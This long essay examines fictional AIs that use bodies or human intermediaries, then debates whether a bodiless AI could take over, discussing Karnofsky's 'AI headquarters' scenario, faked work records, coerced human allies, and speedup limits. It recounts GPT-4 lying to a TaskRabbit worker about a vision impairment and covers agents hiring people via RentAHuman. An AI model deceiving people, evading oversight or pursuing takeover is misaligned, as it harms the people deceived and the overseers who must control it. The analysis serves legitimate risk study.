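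The computer hypnotises Timmie with its lights and makes him much cleverer. That evening he beats his father at chess and gets permission to play with Robby, a robot that the institute has given up on. Timmie repairs Robby the next day and asks him for a kite big enough to ride. Robby refuses because his basic directive forbids him to put the boy in danger. Timmie takes him to the computer to have the directive changed, and the computer makes Robby obey it instead of Timmie, which gives it a pair of hands.

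The plan needs little hypnosis, because Timmie already wants a playmate and a dangerous kite. It also helps that adults ignore him. When he marches a six-foot robot into the scientists' common room, nobody is impressed. Conlan (2023), in *The Invisible Boy (Pan Productions, MGM, 1957)*, points out that Timmie feels invisible at home well before Robby makes him literally invisible. Timmie can rebuild a robot and ask the computer to alter its safety rules without giving the explanation an employee would have had to give.

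The computer then moves on to adults. Robby abducts scientists and officers one by one, and a doctor finds a transistor device in the body of a murdered colonel. When Merrinoe telephones the president, colleagues under the computer's control drag him away and say that all is well. The computer plans to launch itself into orbit on a military rocket and control the Earth from there, but it needs a combination that only Merrinoe knows. With Timmie strapped down inside the rocket, it threatens to have Robby hurt him unless his father reveals the combination.

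Robby won't do it. Later the computer orders him to kill both father and son, and he destroys the computer instead.

*The Invisible Boy* already contains nearly every method used in the later stories. Its computer hypnotises people nine years before WOTAN and puts implants in them 61 years before STEM. It takes over someone else's robot, as Ultron does, and threatens a child to control a parent, as ARIIA does. Conlan says it has also altered its own programming seven times in 29 years. AllMovie likens the scene where Robby walks through gunfire to *The Terminator*, and the conversations between Merrinoe and the machine to *Colossus*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Invisible Boy, The* describes the computer as probably the first malign, fully aware one in film. Later writers could have arrived at these methods independently, because a villain without a body has few ways to act.

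The plot has a large hole, though. Near the end, the computer hypnotises Merrinoe himself. If it could do that, it could have got the combination from him at the start and left his son alone.

### Samaritan's ten-year-old spokesman

Samaritan is a surveillance AI with a rival called the Machine. In "The Cold War", an episode from December 2014, it tries to lure the Machine into the open by taking control of New York for 48 hours. It stops crime for a day, then releases people's private information and lets chaos follow. The Machine agrees to talk and sends Root, a woman who speaks for it, to meet Samaritan's representative, a ten-year-old boy named Gabriel Hayward.

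They meet at a desk in an elementary school. Speaking through the boy, Samaritan threatens to destroy the Machine, asks whether it will let its human agents die too, and declares, "I am a god," according to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap*.

Gabriel is a gifted programmer who has hacked the US Department of Defense. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Gabriel Hayward*, Samaritan chose him as its "analog interface" over John Greer, the former British spy who works for it. His job resembles that of the women who repeated a chatbot's words in Corti and Gillespie's experiments, or the children who repeated Stanley Milgram's words. Those speakers hid where the words came from, whereas Root knows who is talking to her.

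Speaking through Gabriel seems to protect Samaritan rather than disguise it. Shortly before the meeting, one of the Machine's allies points a gun at one of Samaritan's adult agents. Root's side is unlikely to do the same to a ten-year-old, so Samaritan can safely make threats through him, but only because its opponents are decent people.

The child's face also affects the audience. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* found the boy terrifying, and the same lines would have been ordinary villain's talk from Greer, an elderly man with a sinister past. One viewer in MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2014), an online discussion of the episode, thought the choice of a child reflected Samaritan's own youth and its lack of care for the people it uses. The viewer also felt that Samaritan exploits Gabriel in a way that the Machine doesn't exploit Root. That seems fair because, although Gabriel is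 a human intermediary rather than a host, a ten-year-old can't properly agree to be the voice of something that wants to rule the world.

### Proteus IV wants to feel the sun

In the film *Demon Seed*, the supercomputer Proteus IV takes over its designer's automated house, imprisons his wife, Susan, and forces her to carry its child. BAMPFA's *Demon Seed* (2003) quotes its complaint, "I cannot feel the sun on my face." Reverse Shot's *Enter the Blue Void* likewise says that Proteus wants a child who can touch and feel the world in ways it can't. The web essay *Demon Seed (1977)* describes the child more practically, as a hybrid of human mobility and computer intelligence. The desire for sensation explains the film better because, as Little White Lies' *Why Demon Seed is the perfect companion piece to…* observes, Proteus doesn't want to rule the world as Colossus does, so it has little practical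 use for a mobile body.

But Proteus wouldn't feel the sun just because its child did. For that, it would have to put its own mind into the child, which would make the child a synthetic body produced through pregnancy. The film leaves unclear whether this happens, since the child speaks in Proteus's voice at the end. The film also avoids a long wait for the child to grow up by placing it in an incubator that speeds its growth.

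### The Puppet Master's case against copying

In *Ghost in the Shell*, Mamoru Oshii's animated film set in 2029, the Puppet Master gives a much fuller argument for having offspring. He is a program created for espionage by Section 6, part of Japan's foreign ministry, and he hacks into people through their brain implants. He became self-aware while moving through the world's networks, which his programmers regard as a bug.

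He takes his case to Major Motoko Kusanagi, a government agent whose body is artificial apart from her brain cells. Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, a transcript of the English dialogue, shows the argument developing in five steps:

1. Living things reproduce and die. The Puppet Master does neither, so he considers himself incomplete.
2. Kusanagi objects that he can copy himself. He answers that a copy is identical, so a single virus could destroy every one.
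3. Copies also never produce anything new.
4. Life survives through diversity. Individuals die and their memories go with them, but their genes continue in new combinations, which avoids "the weaknesses of an unchanging system".
5. He should therefore merge with Kusanagi. She will bear their varied offspring into the net, and he will be able to die.

The second step is sound. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding a fatal flaw in a program. A thousand identical copies all have the same flaw, so the chance of losing every copy is still one in ten. With three programs whose flaws are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. In general, if the chance of losing one program is *q*, the chance of losing all of them is still *q* for identical copies, but *q*<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* unrelated programs. The chance for real offspring would be somewhere in between,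 since they inherit some of their parents' flaws.

New Statesman reads the speech as a warning that one virus could corrupt connected systems. The warning would apply to any building where every computer runs the same software.

### Does he need a body for that?

This argument doesn't require a body. A programmer can write the same program in two different ways, or train a neural network twice on different data, and get versions with different flaws. The Puppet Master could make such versions of himself without leaving the computer network he lives in.

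He might reply that he would choose all the changes, so every version would share his blind spots. This is a better reason to want a partner, because a partner would bring in things he hasn't thought of, but that partner could be another program.

Kusanagi is also a strange choice for the Puppet Master, who values variety. When she asks why he picked her, he says they are alike, "mirror images of one another's psyche". Earlier in the film, Kusanagi tells her colleague Togusa, a family man with an almost entirely human body, that she recruited him because a team whose members all react the same way is predictable. By that reasoning, the Puppet Master should have chosen someone less like himself, such as Togusa.

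The merger doesn't add any diversity at first, either. It turns two minds into one, and the danger he describes shrinks only if that mind has varied descendants.

Death is harder to justify. In nature it makes room for new generations, which matters when food and space are limited. A program could keep its old versions in storage, where they might be useful if the new ones failed. Dying might help his descendants if they were short of computing power, but he never says they are.

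His remaining reason is that living things die, and he wants to be a living thing. This is close to wanting a body for its own sake, though he wants to be alive rather than to have a physical form. The first step of his argument is weak here, because plenty of living things never reproduce. Kusanagi is alive, though she tells him she can't bear children.

According to Scraps from the Loft's plot summary, the Puppet Master in *Ghost in the Shell* wants to live in a physical brain that will eventually die. But in the dialogue, he says he entered his present body because he couldn't get past Section 6's barriers, and he intends his offspring for the net. Khairy (2025) thinks he is driven by fear of being erased, which is hard to reconcile with his looking forward to death. The fairest reading is that he wants descendants who differ from him and a life that can end, and that he merely happened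 to be trapped in a body when he asked for them.

### What these plots do with women's bodies

Both of these machines turn to a woman when they want offspring, although neither is physically male. Splice Today calls the computer in *Demon Seed* "the new patriarch" and finds the film distasteful for having the computer break a woman's will to make her bear a child. A more sympathetic essay from the film distributor Criterion reads the story as an allegory about a woman's right to choose, from the years after the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling in *Roe v. Wade*. Susan wants to kill the child, but her husband, Alex, insists on keeping it, so both the machine and a man overrule her. Both critics may be right, since a film can treat a rape as horrifying and still linger on it for thrills.

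Alex's automated house makes Susan's captivity possible. Blind Field's *The tradwife-ghost in the machine* (2025) connects the house to Judy Wajcman's research on domestic technology. Wajcman argues that the designers of this technology are mostly men who pay little attention to housework, and that their products reinforce the usual division of labour in families.

*Ghost in the Shell* divides critics more evenly. Silvio (1999), in *Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii’s Ghost in the Shell*, first gives the case in the film's favour, which is that Kusanagi outfights her male colleagues and her artificial body makes the usual differences between the sexes seem unimportant. He then argues that the ending undermines this. The Puppet Master tells her that she will "bear my offspring", but nobody gives birth, because the two parents become the new being. Silvio thinks the unnecessary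 language of childbirth makes her a passive, maternal body and him the male who enters it. He also points out that the Puppet Master controls her body during the scene, and that she later wakes in the body of a young girl.

This depends partly on the translation. The transcript has "our varied offspring", which makes Kusanagi a parent rather than a container. She still has to "bear" them, so this wording only partly weakens Silvio's objection.

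Orbaugh's reading in *Sex and the Single Cyborg* (2002) works as a reply to Silvio, though she doesn't mention Silvio. By the time of the merger, both bodies are female torsos without arms or legs, lying side by side. In ordinary reproduction, only the woman takes in another person's genetic material and gives birth. In the merger, either mind can enter the other regardless of sex, so Orbaugh sees a new kind of reproduction rather than a disguised version of the old one. Ashby, in an essay on three Japanese animated works, finds that women in them take control of their bodies from governments, companies and fathers, and win the right to copy or reproduce those bodies. Kusanagi's situation supports this. She would have to give her original body back if she left her job, but her colleague Batou buys the replacement on the black market. It is a child's body because he couldn't find another.

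Kusanagi also has far more say than Susan. She goes after the Puppet Master without waiting for backup because she wants to connect to his mind. Once connected, she asks what will happen if she dies and demands a guarantee that she will still be herself, but he tells her there isn't one. According to the plot summary, she agrees to merge, but she never says yes in the dialogue, and snipers destroy both bodies moments later.

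## Can an AI without a body be dangerous?

The Puppet Master in *Ghost in the Shell* commits his crimes by hacking into people's brain implants, so he is dangerous before he has a body. Real AI has no such implants to exploit, and people who doubt that it could threaten humanity often point out that it has no body. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this the best possible counterargument to his own fears, though he doesn't accept it.

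The strength of the objection depends on what the AI is trying to do. An AI can steal money or publish someone's secrets without any physical work. Overthrowing governments would take a lot of physical work, and surviving without people would take even more.

### Karnofsky's hostile planet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a full version of the argument that AI doesn't need a body to be dangerous in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to suppose that people have built many AI systems about as capable as humans, and that for some reason these systems work together to overthrow humanity. By defeat he means that the AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He discusses in other posts why they would try this.

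Karnofsky then compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation but can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we should be worried about these people, and therefore about a similar number of AIs.

The AIs in his scenario can earn money from research and financial trading, and can operate robots and military equipment remotely. They can also recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or promising to treat them well after the takeover. A human ally can sign a lease, but an AI could do some tasks alone, such as renting a server, which doesn't require anyone to appear in person.

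The comparison with people on another planet makes AIs look more self-sufficient than they are. AIs run in data centres that people build, power and repair, whereas people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, and nobody here could switch them off.

In another respect, the comparison makes AIs look weaker. The people on the other planet would start with no access to our machines. Karnofsky expects businesses to put AI in charge of cars, robots and perhaps weapons because it is profitable, so such an AI would start with many machines it could use to act in the physical world.

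### Where the hundreds of millions come from

Karnofsky estimates that whoever builds the first human-level AI could immediately run several hundred million copies of it. The number comes from a report by AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power such a system might need. Karnofsky assumes the system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person can do while working remotely.

He also assumes that training it takes 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for one year. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers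 and run more copies.

The result depends only on the ratio between the two assumptions. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, which was the report's central estimate, the computing used in the same training run could run only 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central estimates would raise his figure, because they also include a larger training run.

Karnofsky's forecast is old and was only ever a rough illustration. Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, now thinks that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be only a year or two away, though it might take considerably longer. He expects its developer to be able to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 100 times human speed could do as much thinking as 100 million people, so the workforce he predicts would be about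 the same size as Karnofsky's but would arrive much sooner.

A large workforce is also less useful than it sounds. A manager with a million new researchers would need to decide what each should do and stop them duplicating one another's work. Their designs would have to go through prototypes, factories, safety tests and regulators before anyone could sell the products. Most of the researchers would spend their time waiting, unless they worked on something like software that needs little physical testing.

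Governments might see the first such system as a military advantage and, rather than leave it to a company, build it at guarded sites with their own power supplies. That could make it harder for the AI to escape, but it would also give the AI a base that is hard to attack.

An AI could be dangerous even without hundreds of millions of copies, though. Karnofsky also describes a world in which people are cautious and run very few AIs. There, a single AI hacks into enough servers to copy itself, recruits a few people and starts making money. To outsiders, the operation looks like a group of people renting computers to trade shares.

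### Why not switch it off?

Karnofsky agrees that the off switch would hinder hostile AIs. But he thinks they could set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. A human ally would own it, so the authorities would have no obvious reason to raid it. Once it had enough weapons and human supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Alternatively, the AIs could stay on a company's servers and fake the records to appear to be doing their jobs.

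The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that an AI without a body could build an army. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and a million virtual workers. A large factory needs a permit nearly everywhere in the developed world, he argues, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The AI would also have to recruit skilled workers, who would eventually notice that they were making killer robots. If it moved to a deserted island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would wonder about the deliveries. It could instead pay for many small secret workshops, but these could make only small arms, and a global war also requires large equipment.

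His readers suggested ways around this problem. One noted that workers in an Amazon warehouse already pack items by following a computer's instructions. An AI that controlled the warehouse could post parts to people across the country, then phone them with a faked voice and persuade them to assemble drones. Another reader said he could earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. Lee liked the warehouse example but couldn't see how anyone would get from consumer drones to ruling the world.

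Lee's objection works well against an AI that wants a conventional army, since armies are large and hard to hide. It is weaker against one that wants a biological weapon, which Karnofsky also mentions and which wouldn't need a tank factory. It also doesn't cover weapons that governments have already built and connected to an AI, as the US government does in *Colossus*. Lee accepts this last point and concludes that people should keep AI away from weapons and other critical infrastructure.

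Much of Karnofsky's case also depends on the AIs cooperating. When critics suggest that different companies' AIs would keep each other in check, he replies that what matters is the total strength of AIs against people. That is true if the AIs are all on the same side. If half of the 300 million copies kept working for their owners, those copies could search for the other AIs' headquarters and report it.

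### The version with superintelligence

An older version of the argument assumes an AI far cleverer than any person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists what such a system might be able to do. In Karnofsky's summary, it could design better AI, hack into software around the world, manipulate people and get rich. It could also plan well enough to avoid trying anything that people might detect and stop, and invent weapons that are quick and cheap to build but can defeat existing armies.

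Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity, and that starting out inside a computer wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* argues that a dangerous superintelligence needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Even if robots were physically impossible, a very rich and clever AI could pay or manipulate people to do its work without their knowing what it was for. ARIIA uses the gem cutter this way in *Eagle Eye*. The institute adds that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

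The tiger comparison needs some care, because a clever person alone in a forest with a tiger is in serious trouble. People control tigers with fences, guns and tranquilliser darts, which took thousands of years of physical work to develop. An AI could use things that people have already made and hire people to operate them. But if its plan requires a new weapon, somebody still has to build and test it.

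Amodei doubts that an AI would need a physical presence to control events, because people already do a great deal of work for bosses and customers they have never met. An AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or pay people to do the work, as Will Caster does with his builders in *Transcendence*.

### Kevin Kelly against "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks people who expect superintelligence to transform the world overnight confuse intelligence with work. He calls this mistake thinkism, which *The Thinkism Fallacy* defines as the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. He suspects it appeals to clever people because they credit their success to being clever.

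In his longer essay *Thinkism*, Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears in February 2045 and says "not much" happens the next day. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading every paper and thinking hard, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, which can't go faster than the cells grow. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell faster than real time, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells.

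Kelly is arguing against a scenario in which an AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, then orders some from laboratories by email. Two days later the proteins arrive in the post and assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which begins to build more advanced machines. Machines this small are called nanotechnology, and they would solve the body problem almost completely, since the AI could make whatever it wanted without human workers.

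Part of this scenario has since come true. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded where decades of physics modelling had struggled, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei treats it as evidence that AI can transform biology. But the tiny machines did not follow two days later, as they do in the scenario. This suggests that Kelly was right to doubt that everything else would follow at once, even though AI did solve a hard scientific problem, as Kelly's opponents expected.

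Kelly goes too far when he tells readers they can relax. His argument is about how soon an AI could make discoveries that require experiments. An AI could empty bank accounts or blackmail a politician without discovering anything, and one that needed ten years of experiments could still be dangerous after finishing them.

A commenter on *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI could improve its own research methods without any experiments. It might then need fewer experiments for its other research.

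### How much time can faster thinking save?

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are physical work that has to be done in sequence. An AI that thinks infinitely fast would cut the project to 20 days, making it five times faster. More intelligence can't shorten it further unless it also changes the physical work.

The earlier formula, *t*/*s* + *p*, gives the time a project takes. To get the speed-up instead, let *f* be the share of the original time that goes on thinking, with *s* again as how many times faster the AI thinks. Then:

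speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* at 0.8, thinking ten times faster makes the project about 3.6 times faster. Thinking a hundred times faster makes it only 4.8 times faster, so most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase. As *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which is five here. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

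The limit depends heavily on *f*. It is 100 if thinking takes up 99 percent of a project, but only two if thinking takes up half. Writing malicious software is close to the first case, and building a power station is probably nearer the second.

Even a fivefold limit on the speedup may not be reassuring. A secret weapons programme that would take people five years would take one, leaving a government little time to discover it and agree on what to do.

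### When the formula misleads

The time needed for the physical part often isn't fixed, although the formula treats it that way. Suppose the 20 days in the example consist of ten experiments that take two days each. If every experiment depends on the result of the one before, they take 20 days however many laboratories the AI has. But an AI with ten laboratories could run independent experiments all at once and finish in two days, which would raise the limit on the speed-up from five to 50.

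A better researcher may also need fewer experiments. If careful design makes five experiments as informative as the original ten, the physical part falls to ten days even when they run one after another, and the limit becomes ten. Hiring more people helps with work that can be shared, such as unloading a lorry, but it doesn't make cells divide or concrete set faster.

To allow for all this, let *k* be how many times faster the physical part becomes:

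speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*k* + *f*/*s*)

Thinking speed affects only *s* directly, and nobody can calculate *k* for an AI that doesn't exist yet.

The formula can also overestimate an AI's speed. If an AI produces a new design every hour but a laboratory can test only one a month, the designs will queue, and the AI can lose much of the time it saved by thinking quickly. A plan may also fail in testing and have to start over, and each failure adds more physical work.

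Amodei, a former biologist, tries to guess the answer for one field. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists several things that limit what it can do, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and the laws of physics. Some experiments must be done in sequence, so a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum length that more intelligence can't reduce.

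But he also thinks that many major discoveries in biology are independent of one another, so an AI could work on them in parallel. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. For most of that time they weren't waiting for experimental results, so a better thinker might have realised it sooner.

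Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. By the formula, unavoidable delays would then take up no more than a tenth of the original time. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because a lot would have to go right at the first attempt. Both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, but a single year leaves little time to repeat failed experiments.

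Some critics think even this is too cautious. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter asks how anyone could be confident that nothing could speed up or avoid these bottlenecks. The question is fair for any particular bottleneck, but it doesn't justify assuming that all of them will disappear. A clever AI might find a substitute for a slow animal experiment, but it would still need to check that the substitute worked.

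### Could an AI skip ahead to nanotechnology?

Nanotechnology is the main way *k* could become enormous. If a machine can copy itself from common materials, one machine becomes about a billion after 30 doublings, and the AI would need human help only with the first.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how likely superintelligent systems are to direct people and robots in a laboratory to build small, partly biological machines that reproduce. Cotra can imagine this happening and finds it hard to justify a very low probability for it. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way in the end, but he thinks it may need a completely different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

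Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are physically possible, but not that anyone can design one to order, or how many failed attempts the first would take. Sarah Constantin now expects machine learning to produce real minds, which she used to doubt, but in *Rethinking AI* she still holds that a mind can master the physical world only by interacting with it. If she is right, the AI in the nanotechnology scenario would first have to spend a long time in the laboratory, and its human assistants would have many chances to ask what they were making.

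### Limits outside the machine

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that the physical world is only one of several things that slow AI down. AI has effects when people use it, not when a company develops it, and people adopt new technology slowly because they have to turn a model into a product, learn how to use it, and change their organisations and laws. An AI can't remove these obstacles by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is well known.

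They also argue that we should measure power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and say people get most of it from tools and institutions. The stories fit this view well. Will Caster is no less intelligent in a warehouse than in Brightwood, but far less powerful.

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a crash on a real road can kill someone, so developers had to expand their tests gradually. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

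In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the long delay came from AI's need for huge amounts of data, and that future systems may not need as much. That shows it needn't always take twenty years. But a teenager has already spent sixteen years or so moving around in a body, learning how objects fall and what people do at the edge of a pavement. An AI might get some of that knowledge from video, but it's unclear how much.

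The group has a better reply about adoption. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at careful users such as hospitals, but the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. Many doctors, for example, consult chatbots without waiting for their hospitals' approval. The group accepts that factories and robots will present more obstacles than office work.

Many of the obstacles are rules and precautions, which would restrain a hostile AI less than an honest company. A drug company spends years on clinical trials because the law requires them and because it doesn't want to poison its customers. A hostile AI wouldn't care about breaking the law or poisoning people. Amodei similarly says that a well-behaved AI would respect human constraints, and that one that didn't would raise a different set of problems. Both the company and the hostile AI would still have to wait just as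 long for cells to grow and concrete to set.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that society enforces its rules. The permit office Lee describes delays honest builders, but it also gives someone a chance to notice a dishonest one.

### An AI that still needs people to repair it

An AI that defeated humanity would also have to keep its own computers running. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. They would need to run the power stations, mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the robots that did all this.

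Cotra thinks it more likely than not that such AI will exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at under 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks it may never happen. Much of their disagreement is about how soon robots will be cheap, reliable and good with their hands. Lee also raises the problem of knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

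Both guess that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Until that number falls, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. This gives an AI that plans ahead a good reason to keep people alive, but it could keep them as forced labourers, as WOTAN does. An AI that didn't plan ahead, or didn't care whether it survived, would have no such reason.

An AI could use people who aren't experts. Cotra describes workers who wear head cameras and earpieces and do physical tasks under an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because they would have to be in many different places, from mines in Chile to telephone poles. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if robots did most of the work. At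 that point, she says, a hostile AI might need only a small group of people who were threatened or willing.

Her workers are human intermediaries much like Isabella in *Her*, and they use the same equipment. The number of intermediaries matters a great deal, because a machine could plausibly bribe or frighten a few thousand people in secret, but not tens of millions.

### Did safety writers take anything from the films?

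The AI headquarters that Karnofsky describes looks a lot like Brightwood in *Transcendence*. In both, a machine makes money on the markets, gets a human ally to own the property, and may put its computers underground. But nothing in his post suggests that he got the idea from the film. The films he does mention are the *Terminator* series, which he uses to explain what he means by AI disempowering humanity, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". He and the film's writer could easily have come up with the same plan separately.

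Safety writers more often argue against the images in science fiction. The Future of Life Institute complains about newspapers that illustrate articles on AI with armed robots, and about journalists who fixate on metal monsters with shiny red eyes. Its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the humanlike robots of fiction with real AI, which includes search engines and autonomous weapons. But its reading list includes two articles about *Transcendence* and a book it recommends for a more plausible *Terminator* scenario. *Transcendence* evidently prompted people to write about AI, but a reading list isn't evidence that they took any arguments from the film.

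Amodei is torn about science fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says that a "sci-fi" tone makes people take predictions less seriously. He also thinks mind uploading, which begins the plot of *Transcendence*, will probably take more than five to ten years even after powerful AI arrives. Yet he discusses an Iain M. Banks novel in the same essay, and admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule because fiction is one of the few sources of large thought experiments about the future. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and takes a heading from HAL's most famous line. He uses Banks, *Contact* and HAL as illustrations, and none of those stories is about a machine that wants a body.

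Amodei also suggests that fiction could influence AI directly. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about AIs that rebel, and he thinks these stories might shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour and so make it more likely to rebel. He presents this as one of several things that could go wrong rather than something that has happened, and he doesn't mention bodies. If he is right, though, a model could also learn from films that machines are supposed to want bodies.

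Safety writers also write fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI that escapes and takes over. A story can make an abstract argument easier to test, because the writer has to decide who carries out each task, such as signing a lease or driving a lorry. It also risks what Bostrom called "good story bias", the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of scenarios that make good stories.

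Lee told his readers at Understanding AI that he would love a short story with a realistic AI takeover, because he couldn't fill in the steps himself. One reader offered a passage by the novelist Neal Asher about a "Quiet War", in which AIs take control of communications and weapons while human leaders are busy fighting each other. The AIs also set themselves up as companies and hire human mercenaries. Lee replied that he found it entirely plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything, which was why they shouldn't.

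## Do people already do physical work for AI agents?

People have already done small jobs for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Since February 2026, agents have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman, which lists more than 787,000 profiles. Far fewer people seem to have done any work through it, and the customer is usually a person rather than an AI agent. Cotra's workers, who wear head cameras and follow an AI's instructions through an earpiece, are still a forecast.

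### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known early case is a 2023 test of OpenAI's model GPT-4. Before the model's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether it could gather resources and copy itself. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how the model asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The researchers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide the truth and invent an excuse. It claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

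The researchers did much of the work in this episode, though people often retell it as the story of an AI that hired a man and lied to him. GPT-4 couldn't operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the pages to it. In *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that the researchers also suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 seems to have come up with the excuse itself.

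The test was weak evidence that GPT-4 could organise a job alone, and in early experiments ARC found it ineffective at copying itself or acquiring resources. It was better evidence about the worker, who asked whether the customer was a robot and accepted a false answer. Someone who takes a tiny job online has little reason to investigate the customer. Agents can now use browsers themselves, so they no longer need a researcher to click for them.

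### How an agent hires someone on RentAHuman

The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder, Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman in early February 2026. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) compares it to a bare-bones version of freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. Unlike those sites, it allowed a program to do the hiring. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a joke, although it did work.

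Someone looking for work creates a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. The owner of an AI agent connects it to the site through either an API, which lets programs send each other requests, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside software. The agent can then search for people by location and rate and message them, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026) explains. The agent can also post a job, which the site calls a bounty, and choose among the applicants.

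According to RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, the worker then does the job and sends proof, the customer checks the proof against the request, and the site releases the payment from escrow. The first payments were in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. By July the site was using cards and bank transfers.

To pay for work, the agent needs a user's card details or login, as legal scholar Joshua Krook notes of hiring sites in general. The user therefore agrees to the spending at the start, but may never see the individual jobs.

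In one early case, according to Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. This is close to what the site promises, since the agent itself decided what to do.

### What was on offer in February

On 20 February 2026, two independent researchers downloaded every public job listing on the site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) counted 303 listings from the site's first two weeks. One listing can ask for hundreds of people to do the same thing, and the 12,049 bounties advertised on the homepage that day exactly matched the total number of places for workers in those listings. Two days earlier, Semafor had reported more than 11,000 job ads on the site, probably also counting places.

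Excluding two joke listings for about $1 million each, pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with a median of $25. More than a third of the listings offered less than $10. Although the site sells access to human bodies, nearly 92 percent of the listings allowed remote work. A typical mass job was to follow a social media account, which an AI could do without a body if the social network didn't try to block programs.

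People were keen to work. The median listing drew 29 applications, and the most popular drew 7,815. But of the 303 listings, 168 were still open, 50 had been cancelled, 39 had a worker assigned, 9 were partly filled and only 37 were marked as completed. (Another passage in the paper has 295 listings filled or partly filled, which can't be right if this breakdown is.)

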